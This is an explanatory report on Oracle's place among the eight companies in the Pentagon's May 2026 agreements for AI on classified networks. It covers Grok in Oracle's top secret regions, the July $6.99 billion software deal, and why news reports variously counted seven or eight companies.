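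On March 31, Oracle (2026) announced a cloud environment within its National Security Regions where defense contractors can work together on classified projects, with access to unnamed "leading AI models." The environment was still undergoing a security review, including simulated attacks. Oracle expected authorization for secret work by summer 2026 and for top secret work after that.

### Grok on the top secret cloud

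Oracle announced on January 13, 2026 that OCI Generative AI, its counterpart to Azure OpenAI and Bedrock, was available in its top secret regions, according to IC News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle’s Top Secret Classified regions*. In its own post, Oracle named xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast as models for those regions and recommended them for extracting data, writing code and summarizing text. Each customer gets a group of chips that no other customer can use.

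News of xAI's agreement with the Pentagon on classified use came almost six weeks later. A cloud company can offer a model before a particular customer has agreed to use it, and intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon also use Oracle's top secret regions.

Oracle wrote in the post that the Grok models are "hosted on the xAI platform", on servers that keep no data after answering. That is hard to reconcile with a closed network, because a top secret region has no connection to xAI's ordinary servers. The description would fit an ordinary cloud customer, whose questions travel to xAI. Either xAI's software runs inside the region, or Oracle copied the sentence from a description of its commercial service.

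Oracle is also a plausible host for the Grok model in Maven, but this is a guess because the Pentagon has not said whose data centers hold it. Oracle had announced Grok for a top secret cloud by January, and neither Microsoft nor AWS has announced it for a classified one. But Vincent does not mention Oracle in her September account of Grok's use in Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called Maven's version the "Grok Gov Model", which may differ from the versions Oracle listed.

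For other models, Oracle had mostly announced plans. In *Oracle Expands AI Infrastructure Options for U.S. Government Customers*, Oracle executive Guerra (2026) wrote on March 31 that the company planned to offer Grok, NVIDIA's Nemotron models and NVIDIA's B300 chips in its government regions, "subject to service readiness and regional infrastructure availability". He did not say which regions, but he probably meant at least some unclassified ones, since Grok was already in the top secret regions. In a separate post, Oracle described Nemotron 3 Super as "soon to be available" on its government cloud, again without mentioning classified regions.

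None of these announcements names a model for Oracle's secret (Impact Level 6) regions. Oracle promises to bring all its commercial cloud services to the National Security Regions, but it says on its defense page that each service must first pass certification and that some will never be suitable. A model's availability on Oracle's commercial cloud is therefore weak evidence that it is also available in a secret region.

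### How far "any model" goes

Oracle's Model Import feature best supports the phrase "infrastructure for other companies' models." Oracle says customers can copy a model into the service from the public site Hugging Face or from their own Oracle storage. The service then gives the model an address where other programs can send it questions. It accepts only model architectures on Oracle's supported list. A team on a closed network would have to import from storage, if Oracle offers Model Import there.

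A team whose model is not on the list could instead rent whole servers and install its own software. Oracle says its classified regions have such servers with NVIDIA graphics chips. The "any model" claim is therefore close to true for open models and for models the Pentagon has trained itself, as long as the chips have enough memory.

Oracle alone cannot deliver everything the phrase implies for proprietary models. If the Navy planning office in the earlier example wanted to move its work from Microsoft's secret cloud to Oracle's, it could not take GPT-5.2 with it. OpenAI would have to license a copy to Oracle, and the new service would need its own authorization. The office could switch to Grok if Oracle had it at the secret level, but would then have to retest its planning software with the new model.

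This limits how much protection Oracle gives the Pentagon as an additional cloud supplier. If another company's data centers failed or its hosting contract ended, Oracle could take over work that uses open models, but it would need the maker's prior agreement to take over work that depends on a proprietary model.

### Is Oracle a frontier AI company?

The Pentagon's label, "frontier artificial intelligence companies", suggests firms that develop the most capable models, but Oracle's own documents suggest that it hosts frontier models made by other companies. In *Generative AI Service*, Oracle offers models "from our AI partners", and *Generative AI Service Partners* describes its arrangements with Google, Meta and Cohere. Grok comes from SpaceX and Nemotron from NVIDIA.

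A post on X from Michael's office used wording that fits Oracle better. According to Breaking Defense, it said Oracle had joined the companies "deploying frontier capabilities" on classified networks, and a company can deploy a model that another company built. Still, the only models Oracle had named for its classified regions belonged to the Grok 4 generation, and xAI had released Grok 4 by July 2025. AWS added Grok 4.6 to its unclassified government cloud in 2026. Oracle may have updated its classified copies without saying so, but if it has not, even "frontier capabilities" would overstate what Oracle supplies.

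### The July 2026 software agreement

On July 23, 2026, the Pentagon announced a much larger deal with Oracle, an Enterprise Software Agreement worth up to $6.99 billion over ten years. Readers could easily mistake that figure for the price of the May agreement, which came less than three months earlier. Kim Lynch, who runs Oracle's government business, spoke for the company in both press releases. In the July release, Oracle (2026), she called the deal a more efficient path to "Oracle cloud and AI technology".

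The Department of War's *Contracts for July 23, 2026* (2026) lists the purchases as software licenses, maintenance and support, consulting, help for customers in using the products, and software as a service, meaning programs that Oracle runs and customers reach over a network. It does not mention renting servers or graphics chips. In the department's *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement to Accelerate the Arsenal* (2026), officials describe the deal as covering the department's "on-premises" use of Oracle, meaning software on its own computers.

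Oracle's software deal with the Pentagon is meant to stop different parts of the military from buying the same products separately. *Oracle wins Pentagon software deal worth up to $7bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares it with a $9.69 billion agreement in May that did the same for Microsoft licenses. Neither deal's value is the price of that company's classified AI agreement.

The $6.99 billion is a maximum. The first five years are worth up to $3.31 billion, and the Pentagon can choose to extend the agreement by another five, which would raise the maximum by about $3.68 billion. It committed no money at signing and will pay only as military organizations place orders.

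The Navy negotiated the deal and awarded it directly to Oracle without competition. Oracle is the contractor for its own products, whereas for the Microsoft licenses the Navy signed with a reseller, Dell's federal arm, according to GovCon Wire's *Oracle Lands Potential $7B Navy IDIQ Under DOW Enterprise Software Initiative*. The Pentagon said the deal was its first direct-award contract with Oracle for on-premises software. A summary line in TechRadar's *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War* (Collins, 2026) exaggerates this, calling it the Pentagon's first direct-award contract ever. The Pentagon's contract list for the same day includes an F-35 engine contract that also had no competition.

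The Pentagon projects savings of at least $441 million over the life of the agreement, or $44 million a year over ten years. That is about 6% of the agreement's ceiling. The Pentagon attributes the savings to combining scattered purchases but does not say what spending it used for comparison. Actual savings will depend on how much the military orders.

The best evidence that this money is not for the May agreement is that the Navy had planned the purchase almost five months before the agreement was announced, and before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. SAM Daily's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source Department of Defense Enterprise Software Initiative* (2025) reproduces a Navy notice of December 5, 2025, with the same contract number as the July award. HigherGov's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source Department of Defense Enterprise Software Initiative* gives an estimated value of $7.13 billion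 over the same two five-year periods. The notice included hardware, which is missing from the July list. Neither the Pentagon nor Oracle mentioned the May agreement in July.

The December notice also suggests that Oracle's promise of "no lock-in" has limits. The Navy justified skipping competition by saying that Oracle was the only responsible source and that no other products would meet its needs. By July it had changed its legal justification to the public interest, without explaining why. Oracle has supplied the department since the 1990s, and moving decades of records and the programs built around them to another database would be slow and expensive. The Pentagon might be able to change AI models on Oracle's cloud fairly easily and still find it very hard to leave Oracle.

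If the Pentagon pays Oracle for classified AI computing, the orders will more likely go through Oracle's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, which Defense Daily's *Contract Award* describes as covering cloud services at every classification level. The July agreement could overlap slightly with the May one, since a military office might use it to buy Oracle software with AI built in, which Oracle said in May was among the things it supplies. But no published order links the two agreements.

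## Why some reports counted seven companies and others eight

The reports differ because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after its morning announcement and changed the number of companies in its press release from seven to eight. News organizations that used the morning version reported seven, and that number still appears in many copies of their stories.

### The order of events on May 1

In its morning release, the Pentagon named all of the final eight companies except Oracle. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026), a story from the legal news service Law360, is time-stamped 11:41 am Eastern, so the announcement was public by then. Emil Michael discussed the agreements on CNBC the same morning and gave only Microsoft and AWS as examples of infrastructure companies, possibly because Oracle was not yet on the list.

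Later in the day, Michael's office wrote on X that Oracle had "officially agreed to join the list of AI companies" working on the classified networks. Breaking Defense quotes the post but does not give its time. The outlet updated its story at 1:05 pm and 4:05 pm to add further details from the Pentagon and the news about Oracle, but does not specify which update added the Oracle news. If it was the first, the post was up by 1:05 pm. Otherwise, it could have gone up as late as about 4 pm. Federal News Network describes the same sequence, also without times.

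Oracle issued its own release, dated May 1 with no time given. It reused much of the Pentagon's morning text, including the phrases "AI-first fighting force" and "decision superiority across all domains of warfare". Oracle wrote "lawful use" where the Pentagon had written "lawful operational use", probably as a shorter form of the same standard.

Oracle and the Pentagon had probably settled most of their agreement before the morning announcement, because a release with prepared quotations from both sides takes time to write and approve. Neither has explained why the announcement left out Oracle. The Pentagon was still negotiating with AWS late the night before, and Oracle may have finished a few hours after a deadline that AWS only just met.

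The Pentagon then revised its release to include Oracle. NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026), time-stamped 4:29 pm, lists eight companies in the same order as the revised release. The revision was therefore probably online by then, unless NTD later edited its story without changing the time stamp. A copy of the official page saved on May 4 also lists eight companies, so the revision was made no later than that date.

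### Two versions of one press release

The Pentagon also emailed its releases to subscribers, and one subscriber's blog preserves the morning version. In that copy, the War Department announces agreements with "seven of the world's leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". The official page has "eight" in the same sentence. The Pentagon also added Oracle to the end of the lists in the first and second paragraphs. The rest of the text, including the title and subtitle, is identical, and both versions are dated May 1.

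Breaking Defense independently reported that the first release listed seven companies, and an early Bloomberg story also said the Pentagon's statement referred to seven. The blog is useful mainly for the exact wording, and would be weak evidence on its own because its owner could have changed the text.

The second list is more informative than the first because it names the companies that the Pentagon says "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. By adding Oracle to that list, the Pentagon attributed to Oracle a commitment it had already described for the other seven. It wrote nothing new about Oracle's part, so the revised release is poor evidence of how Oracle's agreement differs from the others.

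The War Department did not note the change on its page, either in the copy from May 4 or in one saved in August. Anyone who opens the page now will see eight companies under the original date and could easily conclude that the reporters who wrote "seven" had miscounted.

Trade publications were more open about their changes. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) ends with an editor's note that the article now reflects "the addition of Oracle in the Department of Defense press release". The web addresses of that article and Breaking Defense's article still contain the 7 from their original headlines.

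### How the first count survived

Many readers saw the news in stories that agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell to other outlets. When an agency updates a story, an outlet's published copy may stay the same unless the outlet's staff or software replaces it. Several such copies still gave the morning count of seven companies. They include *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story published by KSL, and *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, a CNN report by Valinsky on the website of the local station KEYT.

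When Bloomberg added Oracle to its story, it removed the company counts instead of correcting them. The earlier version, republished by Advisor Perspectives, opens by saying that the Pentagon had struck agreements with "four more technology companies" and later says that the Pentagon's statement "refers to all seven companies". Bloomberg counted NVIDIA, Microsoft, Reflection and Amazon as new, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google as companies that had recently agreed to similar deals. The later version, republished by ThePrint, says only "more technology companies" in its opening and says that the statement refers to "the technology companies involved". It also includes the X post about Oracle and quotations from Oracle's release.

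Some readers may remember a total of four because Bloomberg counted only the companies it considered new that morning. Oracle made five, and the three earlier companies bring the total to eight.

Two other outlets published stories with inconsistent counts, probably because an editor updated one sentence and missed the other. NTD referred to "seven leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies" in its first sentence and then listed eight, including Oracle. QOSHE's *Major AI firms ink deals for Pentagon's classified systems* (2026), a copy of a story from The Hill, gives the number as eight in its first sentence but names only seven companies in the second.

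Later reports did not always use the later count of eight. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) was updated more than an hour after Breaking Defense's second revision, and its headline still has seven. The next day, an Emirati news site published Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026), which also used seven. Less than an hour later, if its time stamp is in local time, Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, published *PENTAGON ANNOUNCES DEALS WITH AI COMPANIES FOR CLASSIFIED NETWORKS* (2026), a story from China's Xinhua agency that used eight. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026) still used seven two days after the announcement, as did Curry on May 5.

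| Report | Date and time (Eastern) | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense, second update | May 1, 4:05 pm | Eight |
| NTD | May 1, 4:29 pm | Seven, but lists eight |
| SiliconANGLE | May 1, 5:11 pm | Seven |
| Associated Press, Emirati copy | May 2, 4:18 am | Seven |
| Bernama | May 2, 5:03 am | Eight |
| PYMNTS | May 3 | Seven |
| Curry | May 5 | Seven |

Timing explains this pattern better than a disagreement about Oracle would. Reuters, the Associated Press, CNN, SiliconANGLE and Curry all name the same seven companies as the morning release. An editor who left Oracle out on purpose, perhaps because it mainly supplies infrastructure, would have left out AWS for the same reason. No source disputes that Oracle joined.

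Some outlets also reported eight companies in their main text early on. South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*, a Tribune News Service story, opens with "Eight technology companies". The Guardian also used the number eight in its headline, according to the citation in Senator Elizabeth Warren's July letter to Pete Hegseth.

The reports also differ on more important matters than the count. DW, the German broadcaster, wrote that networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 handle information up to the secret level. That is correct for Level 6 but almost certainly wrong for Level 7. NTD found an April 13 notice seeking possible suppliers, in which the Defense Information Systems Agency defined Level 7 as "Top-Secret". Washington Technology and SiliconANGLE both wrote that the companies' tools would be available through GenAI.mil. The Pentagon praised that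 portal in its release but did not say it would give users access to the classified tools.

### Whether Oracle counts as the eighth signatory

Oracle is the eighth company in the Pentagon's announcement. No public document shows which companies had signed a contract by May 1, so whether Oracle is the eighth "signatory" depends on what the word means.

Some news outlets described the deals in stronger terms than the Pentagon did. DefenseScoop (2026) cited the Pentagon's release when it wrote that eight companies "have signed formal agreements", but the Pentagon's own phrase was "has entered into agreements". SiliconANGLE called the deals "procurement contracts", and PYMNTS wrote that the Pentagon had "finalized" them. KSL's summary, which the site says it made with the help of language models, uses "finalized agreements", while the Reuters article below it says only that the Pentagon "had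 reached agreements".

The X post's wording, "agreed to join the list", is weaker still, since it could mean only that Oracle had accepted terms of use. Oracle's release is better evidence. It says that the department "has entered into an agreement with Oracle" and quotes Michael referring to "the War Department's agreement with Oracle". Both parties therefore confirmed that an agreement existed, though neither said whether it was a contract to buy anything.

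The Pentagon spokesperson's remark that only some of the companies were on contract leaves Oracle's status unclear. Breaking Defense does not say when the spokesperson made it. If it came before the X post, it may have covered only the original seven companies.

A company on the list may also have signed its agreement before May 1. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its agreement was the one it had announced about two months earlier. That partly answers one of Warren's July questions, whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, but it does not rule out later amendments.

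The Pentagon's use of the plural "agreements" suggests separate deals, possibly with different terms, although "eight signatories" could also be read as meaning a single document with eight signatures. An unnamed person told the Associated Press that one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. The AP did not identify the company or report that the other agreements contain the same language.

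Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of seven of the companies on the same day she wrote to Hegseth. She asked each to provide "a copy of the signed agreement" and to identify the products or services it covered. She noted that neither the Pentagon nor the companies had made a full contract available. Her wording implies that signed agreements exist but does not prove it.

The seven recipients of that letter do not match the seven companies in the morning release. Warren wrote to Larry Ellison of Oracle but not to OpenAI, and she told each recipient that its company "and seven others" had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. She did not explain why she left out OpenAI. She may have felt less need to question it because it had already published some of its contract language in February, and she discussed criticism of that language in the letter. Someone who saw only the list of addressees could take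 it as support for the count of seven.

Judging by the public evidence, Oracle belongs on the list as much as the others do. Its agreement is better documented than Microsoft's, since Oracle published a statement naming a Pentagon official and Microsoft declined to comment. The count of eight companies is therefore accurate, but the evidence does not establish that Oracle and several of the others have contracts.

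### Oracle's share price

Oracle's shares rose 6.5% that Friday to $171.83, according to the later version of the Bloomberg story.

Bloomberg reported the rise in Oracle's share price alongside the news of the agreement but did not say that the agreement caused it. Regular trading on US stock exchanges ends at 4 pm. If Breaking Defense's 1:05 pm update included the Oracle news, investors had almost three hours to react before the close. If only the 4:05 pm update did, most of the rise may have come before the announcement. A record of the day's trading could help, but even a sharp jump right after the X post would show only that investors welcomed the news. The Pentagon had not published a price, so investors could not have known what the agreement was worth to Oracle.

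### Whether the list changed later

No company is known to have joined or left the list in the months that followed. In July, Warren (2026) still counted eight. She asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tried and failed to reach agreement with any others, and whether it was negotiating or planned to negotiate with more. The May release had left both possibilities open.

Anthropic looked like the most obvious candidate to become the ninth company. Trump said on CNBC on April 21 that the company was "shaping up" after talks at the White House, and CNN reported that the administration had reopened discussions with it. Warren quoted a New York Times report that defense officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the "any lawful use" standard. By September this had not happened. Vincent described the Pentagon's planned mix of models as "excluding Anthropic", and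 Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk.

Later news about companies already on the list can be mistaken for new additions. In August the Pentagon named Starshield AI as the supplier of Grok, but Starshield AI is SpaceX. Oracle's July software contract does not mean that Oracle joined the classified AI effort later than the other seven companies.
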